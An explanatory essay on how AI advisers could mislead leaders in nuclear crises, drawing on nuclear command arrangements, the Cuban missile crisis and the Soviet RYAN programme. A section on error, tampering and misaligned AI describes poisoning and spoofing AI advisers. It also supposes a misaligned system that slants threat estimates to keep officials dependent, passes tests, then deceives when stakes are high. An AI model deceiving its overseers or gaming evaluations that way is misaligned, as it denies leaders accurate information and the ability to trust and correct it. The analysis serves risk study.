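# AI manipulation of leaders and advisers in nuclear crises

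## How leaders decide in a nuclear crisis and where AI enters

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders fear that someone will soon use nuclear weapons. They see almost nothing of the enemy directly. They depend on sensor readings that other people have interpreted, estimates that analysts may have written years earlier, and advisers who tell them what it all means. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to write, sort and summarise some of this material. An AI could therefore change what a leader believes, and so what the leader orders, even if it isn't connected to any weapon.

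Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. An AI adviser is not manipulating a leader if it persuades them with sound arguments or misleads them by mistake, though a mistake could do just as much harm.

### Who can give the order, and how quickly

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). This "sole authority" rests largely on policy tradition. The National Security Council first put it in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

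Advisers still matter because they describe the situation to the president. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders, who assess the attack and explain the options. The president then picks from prepared war plans in a satchel that an aide carries, or asks for a new plan if there is time, and confirms his identity with a code. General Mark Milley, who was chairman in 2021, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service notes that officers who doubt the legality of an order are more likely to seek consultations and changes than to refuse it.

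Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and the launch procedure take up much of that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide. This often-quoted figure applies to a president who wants to launch before incoming warheads damage American forces or the command system. The president could also choose to wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive, and a nuclear war that grew out of fighting in Europe might leave more time. A president considering using nuclear weapons first would not have to decide before incoming missiles arrived. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired air force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work,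 estimates that leaders would have minutes in some scenarios and days or weeks in others.

Russia resembles the United States on both counts. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer list Russia among the states where the leader decides alone and among those that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning.

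In China, the order to launch nuclear weapons comes from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Cunningham (2019) explains in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* that strict control from the top has long been the system's priority. The government repeated the point in an April 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The government wrote that its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, that the commission raises the alert under a nuclear threat, and that a counterstrike follows only after a nuclear attack. Outside analysts describe six stages, from everyday readiness through three classes of preparation to a preparatory order and then a formal order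 to launch.

Whether Xi could decide alone is harder to establish. The commission works under a "chairman responsibility system", which gives its chairman the last word on military affairs. Snape discusses this system in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, in light of the accusation that two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, had trampled on it. But SIPRI suggests that China may require authorisation from a collective body. Both can be true on paper, since the commission could meet and its chairman could still make the final decision, but no public evidence shows which would hold in a crisis. Xi's purge of the high command bears on the advice he gets as well as his authority, because presumably fewer experienced officers remain who would tell him that a briefing was wrong.

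Chinese leaders have probably had more time to decide than American or Russian ones, because China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles and has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. That may be changing. The Pentagon sees China's new missile silos and early-warning satellites as steps towards launching on warning, which Chinese sources call an "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because the same preparations would also suit a country that wanted to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. If the Pentagon is right, the chairman of the Central Military Commission will eventually have roughly as long to decide as an American president, about ten minutes.

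### From raw intelligence to the leader

Information passes through many people before it reaches the leader. It starts as satellite images, intercepted signals, radar tracks and reports from agents. Analysts select from this material and turn it into threat estimates, which are judgements of what an adversary can do and intends to do, often with a stated probability. Briefers cut the estimates down to a page or a few minutes of talk. Advisers then argue about what to do, and the leader hears some of them. Each step discards most of what came before, and a leader in a hurry can't go back and check.

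The last part of the path runs through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them. He concludes that even if a government kept AI out of NC3 altogether, AI elsewhere would still shape the information leaders act on, and they might not know it.

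AI can affect this path at three places. One is decision support, software that gathers information, assesses it or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. SIPRI divides the work of such systems into describing a situation, predicting what will happen next and prescribing a response. Even a system that only describes can push a decision-maker towards escalation through its wording, its layout or the items it puts at the top.

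Intelligence analysis comes earlier in the process and affects more people. An AI that translates intercepts, flags unusual troop movements or drafts a paragraph of an estimate influences everyone who later relies on that estimate, including people who have never used the software. A leader in a nuclear crisis most needs to know the enemy's intentions. SIPRI expects AI to predict well when physics governs the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but to fail more often when it must infer intentions from actions.

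AI can also enter through personal advice, when a leader or someone the leader trusts privately asks a chatbot questions. This requires only a phone, and it bypasses the analysts and briefers, as well as colleagues who might have objected.

### From RAND's forecast to present use

The idea of an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis is older than today's chatbots. In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) set out the results. They thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of its launchers, but that AI could still have influence by advising the people who decide.

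Their argument started from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had just beaten the world champion at Go, and its developers had moved on to StarCraft, a computer game with logistics and armies. Geist and Lohn reasoned that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military war games better than any human. Commanders who had watched it do so would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers.

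They called this trust "potentially unjustified". Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so a system has no record from which to learn what leaders do in one. A system that does well in a war game has shown skill only under the assumptions of the game's designers. Geist and Lohn concede that human advisers have no experience of nuclear exchanges either.

Some participants in the workshops were sure that no one would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could imagine growing comfortable with it. The disagreement seemed to be generational. A well-tested AI adviser might reduce human error. Participants expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability arrived, before users had learned its limits.

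Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, judges that the forecast has largely come true, after eight years instead of twenty-two. His evidence is that the major powers have turned to AI for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity in their command systems. These uses are more limited than a president weighing a machine's views on escalation alongside a general's. Software can now discuss escalation fluently, but there is no public evidence that a government relies on it for nuclear decisions.

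The clearest account of how the United States uses AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) comes from a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). American forces use older, rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres for early warning. The participants could not tell whether the government was considering generative AI, which produces new text or images. They knew of no official guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, and they placed decision support among the higher-risk uses.

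Shanahan, writing that September, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He and the workshop disagree less than it seems, because the workshop counted rule-based programs as AI and Shanahan evidently meant newer systems. He worried more about generative AI outside NC3. US federal agencies were already piloting such tools, and the text they produced could pass into an assessment, and from there into nuclear planning, without a label showing its source. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

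General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Messmer (2025) observes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that elsewhere in the armed forces, AI already serves mainly as decision support. In 2026 a false AI report about a Chinese ship contributed to a military near miss. Private use of chatbots leaves much less of an official trace, so the public record probably understates it.

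### Error, tampering and misaligned AI

A president's staff might read in an AI summary that enemy missile brigades have left their bases when they have not. The false report may simply be an error that no one intended. For example, the system may have misread an image or made a confident claim without evidence, as language models sometimes do.

Someone may also have tampered with the AI system, and Geist and Lohn describe several ways to do it. A hacker can change the data going into the system or change its answer before it reaches the screen. An enemy can poison the data from which the system learns, even by behaving in peacetime in ways that set a false precedent. An enemy can also feed the system misleading inputs once it is in service, which requires no access to it. Such interference can falsely reassure leaders as well as alarm them. In Geist and Lohn's example, an attacker finds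 a pattern of launches that the AI classes as harmless while the missiles are already in flight.

The remaining possibility is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It would produce the false summary because officials' belief in it would serve one of those aims. The aim need not be war; a system that sought influence over policy, for instance, might skew its estimates towards whatever kept officials dependent on it.

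RAND's participants gave little thought to AI that deliberately deceives leaders. They dismissed the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AIs bent on destroying humanity and turned to more mundane problems. That was reasonable in 2017, when no machine could hold a long conversation, let alone sustain a deception. Calabria argues that a more capable AI may make fewer mistakes but is also better at misleading people. If he is right, progress in AI reduces the danger from error but increases the danger from misaligned systems, and officials could come to trust a system because it makes fewer errors, just as trusting it becomes more dangerous.

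The cause of a misleading AI summary matters because the remedies differ. Tests against known answers will catch many errors. Security measures, such as guarding training data and checking where inputs come from, make tampering harder. A misaligned AI could pass both the tests and the security review, then mislead only when the stakes were high enough, so a good record does less to rule out misalignment. All three problems look the same to the person reading the summary, because each appears as a confident sentence in a briefing. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, makes the reader more likely to accept any of them.

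Fakes spread by outsiders are a related problem, often confused with these cases. Shanahan warns of fabricated audio or video of leaders making crisis statements. Such fakes come from outside the advisory path, and a government can defend itself by checking the source. If the forger is really targeting an AI that summarises the news for officials, the case counts as tampering.

Warning sensors can also fail on their own. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that America would start a war with only five, and he knew that the system was new. As Messmer recounts, he did not report an attack, and the cause turned out to be sunlight passing through clouds. The fault in that case was in detection, but an AI adviser could mislead its users even when every sensor worked.

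The time that influence takes matters as much as its source. Fast persuasion works on a leader or adviser during a crisis, over hours or days, for example through a chatbot that argues skilfully for one option. Slow distortion is a slant in threat estimates that builds up over months or years before any crisis begins. A week-long confrontation leaves plenty of time for persuasion, but a president with ten minutes can hear only a short assessment and little argument, and will interpret that assessment based on what he already believes about the enemy. Slow distortion may therefore do the most harm in the shortest crises.

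### A simple model of the decision to strike first

A changed belief can change a leader's orders. A pre-emptive strike, for example, is launched in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. SIPRI identifies this as one route to nuclear war, because a state whose assessments point to an imminent nuclear attack may conclude that striking the enemy's nuclear forces is its best option.

Take a leader who must either strike now or wait. Let C be the cost of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows. Let L be the cost of being struck first, and let p be the chance of imminent attack as the leader believes it to be. Assume that C is the same whether or not the enemy really was about to attack, and that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. The expected cost of waiting is then p × L, and the cost of striking is C. A pre-emptive strike looks better than waiting when

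p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If C = 60 and L = 100, in arbitrary units of harm, the threshold is 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.5 expects a loss of 50 from waiting and 60 from striking, so waits. At 0.7, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70, and striking looks less harmful.

An adviser, human or machine, can tip this choice by changing any of the three quantities:

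| What the leader comes to believe | p | C | L | Threshold (C/L) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | Wait |
| Attack is more likely | 0.7 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | Strike |
| A first strike would cost less | 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 0.4 | Strike |
| Being struck first would be worse | 0.5 | 60 | 150 | 0.4 | Strike |

Most discussion of false alarms concerns p, but Calabria worries mainly about C. Leaders whom AI has made overconfident may overestimate how vulnerable the enemy's nuclear forces are to a first strike, and so underestimate C. Assured retaliation, the foundation of nuclear deterrence, keeps C close to L in the model. The threshold then approaches 1, and leaders would have to be almost certain of an attack to justify striking first. Leaders' estimate of L can also fall. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders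 less worried about losing their forces to a surprise attack, and so less likely to overreact.

The size of a change in belief matters less than whether it crosses the threshold at which the decision changes. A rise in p from 0.55 to 0.65 reverses the decision, but a larger rise from 0.05 to 0.3 does not. Slow distortion and fast persuasion could therefore combine. Years of slanted estimates might raise a leader's starting belief to 0.3 without any visible effect, and a scare that would once have been harmless could then push it past the threshold.

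The model leaves out a lot. Retaliation is uncertain, so C covers a range of outcomes, from a disarmed enemy to the loss of most of one's own cities, and a sensible leader may weigh the worst ones more heavily than an average would. Many people would refuse on moral grounds to start a nuclear war at any value of p. Leaders also have more than two options, since they can disperse their forces, telephone the other side, or hold fire until an attack is certain. Few leaders would put a number on any of the three quantities.

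The most serious omission is the enemy, who faces the same choice. If one side disperses its missiles and raises its alert because its estimate of p has risen, the other side sees those preparations and raises its own estimate. A false belief that an attack is imminent can therefore help cause one.

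## The Cuban missile crisis: how advice moved Kennedy's choice

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers, which he later named the ExComm, spent thirteen days on the problem before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, and only he and perhaps his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew. No other nuclear crisis has left as full a record of what advisers told a leader and when he changed his mind.

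Kennedy's advisers influenced him by choosing which options to put on paper, how to describe them and when to speak. Software that drafts briefings could influence a leader in the same ways.

### The estimate that missiles were unlikely

Soviet ships carried large quantities of arms to Cuba in the summer of 1962. On 19 September, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They accepted that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely. They thought either step would depart from Soviet practice, because Moscow had never taken such a risk before.

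Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the draft had passed through at least eight stages of work and review. Observers had sent more than a thousand reports over six months, but the CIA's inspector general later found only eight that pointed to long-range missiles, and none of those eight had arrived by 19 September. Kent blamed the failure on Khrushchev, saying his gamble was so poor that the analysts could not believe he would make it.

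Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later CIA review of Kent's defence, objects that the analysts assumed, apparently without testing it, that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro's revolution. Khrushchev was counting on working missiles to deter an American attack. John McCone, the CIA's director, came closer. He asked why the Soviets would send Cuba so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something important to protect. He warned senior officials on 10 August and held to his view against his own chief analysts. McCone was inferring this and had no proof, and Kent was right that people soon stop listening to analysts who always predict the worst. Still, eight stages of review did little good when all the reviewers shared the same assumption.

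Better evidence came almost at once. On 21 September the CIA circulated the first credible report of missiles from a human source (Keeley, 2022, *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*), but the agencies did not revise the estimate. An internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), discusses a requirement that photo-interpreters corroborate such reports. This was an obstacle because U-2 spy planes were making few flights over Cuba, owing to bad weather and a wish not to provoke the new air defences. Soviet secrecy also helped hide the deployment. Officers carried every message about it by hand and named the operation after a town in the Russian far north-east (Heitchue, 2022).

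The estimate was therefore an honest error that Soviet deception made harder to correct. It lasted less than four weeks, until a U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, whereas American estimates of Iraq's weapons stayed wrong for years. Kent observed that how a report is received depends partly on who reads it first, because an early reader's disbelief can discredit good information. An AI that sorts incoming intelligence would be the first to read every report.

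### From air strike to blockade

At the advisers' first meeting, on the morning of Tuesday 16 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed either a quick air strike or a slower build-up of pressure, with warnings to allies and to Khrushchev (transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*). The talk soon turned to how large the strike should be. Kennedy was certain that he would at least "take out these, uh, missiles", and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to ask whether he had ruled out a political approach. If Kennedy had needed to decide that day, he would probably have bombed Cuba.

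Kennedy had until the weekend, and before then he gained another option. On Tuesday evening Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, proposed a middle course, a blockade against further weapons combined with open surveillance of the island. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, records him admitting that it had "some major defects". Until he proposed it, anyone who doubted that diplomacy would work had little to support except an attack.

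Meanwhile, the proposed attack was growing. Bundy had described a strike on the missiles alone as limited "in surgical terms", and Kennedy liked it because he could defend it politically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed among themselves that they would rather do nothing than attack so narrowly. They wanted to hit airfields and air defences as well, with perhaps 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. McNamara had apparently warned on Tuesday morning, before the Chiefs drew up this plan, that several hundred sorties, with airfields among the targets, would look like the start of an invasion. By arguing against the small strike, the Chiefs probably helped the blockade, which they disliked even more. General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy on 19 October that the blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" (Naftali, Zelikow and May,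 2001, *Friday, October 19, 1962*).

That same day the advisers, who had seemed close to agreeing on a blockade, split again. Bundy announced that he had spoken to the president and now favoured a strike, and four others agreed with him. According to the published account in *Saturday, October 20, 1962*, Robert Kennedy grinned and replied that he had talked to his brother too. He said that striking without warning would be another Pearl Harbor and was "not in our traditions". Both men were invoking the president's authority in his absence. Bundy had presented the strike as a fitting punishment, but the comparison made it resemble the Japanese attack of 1941. Rusk sent the advisers off in groups to write up both plans.

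Kennedy heard the two plans on 20 October. The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) show that McNamara presented the blockade first, along with a speech that Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen had already drafted to announce it. Intelligence officers had just reported that the Soviets could fire sixteen missiles about eighteen hours after an order. On Tuesday McNamara had insisted that any strike must come before the missiles were ready, because the Soviets might launch any that survived, and by that rule it was now too late. But General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, concluded from the same intelligence that this was the last chance to strike before the Soviets hid the missiles.

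McNamara said that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. On Tuesday he had spoken of two or three thousand Cuban casualties, but now he warned of several thousand dead Russians, which would make Soviet retaliation much more likely. In the threshold model, this warning raised C, the cost of striking first. He also cited a new intelligence estimate that Soviet ships would not force their way through a blockade. The agencies had been wrong when they predicted Soviet caution before, but this prediction was correct.

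Kennedy chose the blockade and told the military to be ready to strike by Monday or Tuesday. The choice left supporters of an attack the possibility of a later strike, because Rusk called the air strike "chapter two" and Robert Kennedy wanted to try the blockade first and bomb if it failed. Rusk also suggested the milder word "quarantine", which the government used in public.

### Saturday 27 October

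The blockade stopped new missiles, but Soviet crews kept working on those already in Cuba. On Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter suggesting that he would remove them if the United States promised not to invade. On Saturday he publicly asked the United States to also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The advisers spent most of that day working out which offer to answer. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight 1987) contains long extracts from the tapes, which Bundy transcribed himself.

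Kennedy wanted to keep the trade as an option. He said that the Jupiters had little military value, that he had tried to remove them the year before, and that most people would think the exchange fair. He could not see how to justify a war over missiles he could have bargained away. Rusk, Bundy and several others replied that the NATO allies would think the United States was selling out Turkey's defence to protect itself. Bundy said everyone in the government who worked on the alliance agreed.

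Kennedy, who had been raising the matter for a week, then asked what the Turks had said. Nobody had talked to them. "We decided not to, Mr. President," Bundy answered. Bundy had just argued that a trade would be easier if the Turks had already accepted that the missiles should go. The advisers' failure to consult Turkey had become a reason to reject the option the president preferred, though nobody had told him anything false.

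Several advisers suggested accepting Friday's offer and leaving Turkey out of the reply, a tactic later called the Trollope ploy after a scene in the novels of Anthony Trollope. An article on the History News Network describes a continuing dispute over who thought of it. Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev could go back to the first offer after making the second in public. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told him he disagreed. Thompson said Khrushchev needed to be able to claim that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy agreed to try the letter, though he still expected Khrushchev to raise Turkey again.

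News then arrived that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Alexis Johnson of the State Department argued that a Soviet crew would not have fired by accident, and the advisers wondered why Moscow had changed its orders. Soviet participants later revealed that Moscow had not changed them and that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's permission. The ExComm discussed bombing the missile site at dawn, but Kennedy decided to wait for a reply from Moscow. The Chiefs were also wary of bombing the site, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. LeMay thought that hitting one site would invite retaliation for little gain, although he and his colleagues had just recommended a large-scale attack on Cuba by Monday, followed by an invasion.

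Some advisers were open to the trade, although Taylor told the Chiefs that Kennedy seemed to be alone in favouring it. While Kennedy was out of the room that evening, McCone said he would trade the Turkish missiles "right now", and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, was ready to accept Khrushchev's offer. McNamara called a trade the realistic solution. By the time Kennedy returned, all three had apparently left to draft messages. Bundy told him that the advisers disagreed and asked Thompson to explain, so Kennedy heard the case against a trade first.

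Kennedy made the trade anyway, in secret. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at about 7:45 that evening and told him that the Jupiters would probably leave Turkey in due course, but not as part of a public deal. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this a "hedged promise". Only a few members of the ExComm knew about it. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove his missiles. Since Moscow had received both Thompson's offer and the president's, the outcome alone can't show whether Thompson or the president had understood Khrushchev better.

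### What the advisers did not know

At a meeting on 20 October, McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Russian accounts after the Cold War put the number at about 42,000. McCone admitted at the same meeting that he did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached the island. Some had, including roughly a hundred tactical warheads, which are smaller weapons for use against an invading army or fleet. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, disclosed the tactical weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992.

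On the morning of 27 October intelligence officers told the Chiefs that Soviet ground forces with modern equipment might be in Cuba, and General Earle Wheeler of the army feared that there were nuclear weapons there. The Chiefs still recommended an invasion. The ExComm worried mainly that Khrushchev would answer an attack on Cuba by moving against Berlin or Turkey. Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use his tactical nuclear weapons without permission, but an invasion would have put him under great pressure to disobey. Because the advisers did not know that he had these weapons, an attack looked less dangerous than it was.

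### Where one trusted source could have changed the outcome

Kennedy could not interpret the U-2 photographs himself. On 16 October Bundy asked how anyone knew what the missiles were. Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, cited missiles seen in the Soviet Union and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, but said he would need his analysts to explain the details. McNamara had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that the missiles were not medium-range. If the interpreters had mistaken them for short-range defensive weapons, Kennedy might not have learned the truth until all of them were ready to fire.

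The strike plan depended just as much on Taylor. He favoured attacking, but he told Kennedy of the targets in Cuba, "We'll never get it all, Mr. President." An adviser more determined to go to war could have promised complete success and removed one of McNamara's main objections.

Thompson had the most influence on 27 October because he knew Khrushchev and most of the others did not. Kennedy would probably have pressed harder for an open trade if Thompson had agreed that Khrushchev could not retreat without a concession on Turkey, and might have struck if Thompson had insisted that the loss of the U-2 meant Moscow was ready for war. But that same evening Thompson favoured destroying an anti-aircraft site, although it would kill some Russians. He thought that talk of a trade had led Moscow to believe the Americans were giving way, and that force would change its mind. His good judgement about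 the letter could have made this much more dangerous recommendation more persuasive.

These advisers seem to have said what they believed. An AI system that identified missiles, calculated the damage from a strike or predicted Khrushchev's reaction would fill the same roles, and a misaligned or compromised system would need to change only one answer to alter the president's choice.

### Was Kennedy hard to steer?

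The crisis can also be read more reassuringly. Kennedy rejected the Chiefs' calls for an attack and defended the trade for hours against his most senior advisers. Blight, in his commentary on the transcripts, concludes that Kennedy would not have gone to war even if Khrushchev had refused the American offer. Bernstein finds that the documents leave the question open. On the tapes, Kennedy, who knew he was recording himself, repeatedly talks of military action within days.

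Kennedy was stubborn about political questions, such as how a trade would look at the United Nations or how quickly the allies would lose their nerve once fighting began, and he knew as much about these as anyone in the room. He relied more on his advisers for the number of missiles, the likely results of a strike and the size of the Soviet force. His resistance to bad arguments would have done little to protect him from false information. He also changed course twice on advice, first from a strike to a blockade and then, at least in public, from the trade to Thompson's letter.

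The psychologist Irving Janis gave the group more of the credit. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he defined groupthink as what happens when people in a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives properly. He blamed it for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which many of the same people had approved. Janis argued that Kennedy changed his methods afterwards by encouraging advisers to question matters outside their own departments, bringing in outside experts, splitting the group up and staying away from some meetings so that people would speak freely.

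Janis drew on Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969). The historian Sheldon Stern, who had worked at the Kennedy Library, later checked the memoir against the tapes and concluded that it was unreliable. Robert had often been more aggressive than he admitted, and the president had done the most to hold the group back. This weakens Janis's case for 27 October, when President Kennedy settled the most sensitive question by keeping it from most of the ExComm. It weakens Janis's account of the first week less, because the president began that week intending to bomb and the blockade came out of the group's arguments.

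A good process might still fail if members trust AI advice selectively. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis with AI advice. Participants accepted the advice when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. The workshop was a discussion exercise, not a controlled experiment. But if presidents behave the same way, it would have been easier for an AI adviser in 1962 to harden Kennedy's first-day preference for an air strike than to talk him out of the missile trade.

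## The Soviet search for signs of a surprise attack, 1981 to 1984

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders received years of reports on whether the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, a slower kind of influence than that of Kennedy's advisers, who changed his mind within days. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, called the effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A computer model scored Soviet power against American power, while officers abroad checked for long lists of warning signs. RYAN is the closest historical parallel to an AI that gathers and scores evidence of an enemy's intentions.

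### Why Moscow feared an attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. Many Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the practical reasons they also had to worry. No Soviet bombers stood on alert, and most missile submarines were in port. NATO planned to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and by Soviet calculations these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but the Soviets believed it was 2,500.

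Soviet doctrine made false warnings more dangerous. Soviet military writers held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would gain an overwhelming advantage. In the threshold model, leaders who believe this will prefer striking to waiting even when they are less certain that an attack is coming.

Some Western observers dismissed the alert as propaganda. Benjamin Fischer, in a study for the CIA (1997), judged genuine fear the better explanation. But Andropov was less certain in private than his orders implied. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Stasi files on a conversation he had in July 1981 with Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Andropov told Mielke that the Americans were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might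 be wrong. KGB officers abroad were told to look for signs of an attack, but were not told of his doubts.

### The computer model

The second part of the board's study, which the National Archives has released with passages blacked out, describes the model most fully. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance of power without one. The database held 40,000 weighted items, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

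The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

Soviet score = 100 × (Soviet power ÷ American power).

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe from an American first strike, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

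The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. The score measured Soviet power relative to American power, which was always set at 100, so it could fall even while the Soviet Union grew stronger. If Soviet power rose from 60 units to 63 while American power rose from 100 units to 140, the score would drop from 60 to 45.

The model measured a gap in strength, so such a fall could not show whether Washington intended to attack. KGB analysts had assumed, before they entered any data, that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, and they interpreted the gap on that basis.

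It is unclear what would have happened if the score had fallen below 40. According to the board, the KGB and military chiefs would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Another passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low, but censors removed the words showing who made the claim. The board found no link between the model and military plans, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that the scores were persuasive, because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and the model turned a confusing question into a number.

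In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles doubts that RYAN had much influence by 1983. He describes it as a KGB institute's research project, still years from completion. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". East German officials were sceptical of Soviet computing, and a senior party official in Moscow later pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles.

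Miles and the board may be describing different systems. His documents mostly concern software for processing signs of an imminent attack, while the board described a model of long-run national strength. The KGB could have had a working model of national strength while its attack-warning software was still unfinished. But the board's sources for the model remain secret, so its figures deserve some caution.

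### What officers abroad had to look for

Andropov gave a new KGB unit until November 1981 to produce the first reporting requirements, although the unit protested that it needed longer. Some officers in the field thought the requirements looked rushed. The KGB sent them first to its stations in the United States and soon afterwards sent a shorter version to those in Western Europe.

In February 1983 stations in NATO countries received a "permanent operational assignment" with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to watch the places where leaders made nuclear decisions, monitor the heads of churches and banks, look for evacuation routes and shelters, and find out how much blood the blood banks held. Headquarters expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack. It required every station to report every two weeks,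 even if the station had found nothing.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists possible signs of an attack in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. It breaks each area into broad tasks, then into measures an enemy would have to take, and finally into things an observer might see. One task was to detect a political decision to attack. Such a decision would require emergency meetings, and an observer might notice an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, or officials all leaving a dinner early. Other entries were closer to real preparations for war, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage or the start of NATO's procedure for nuclear consultations.

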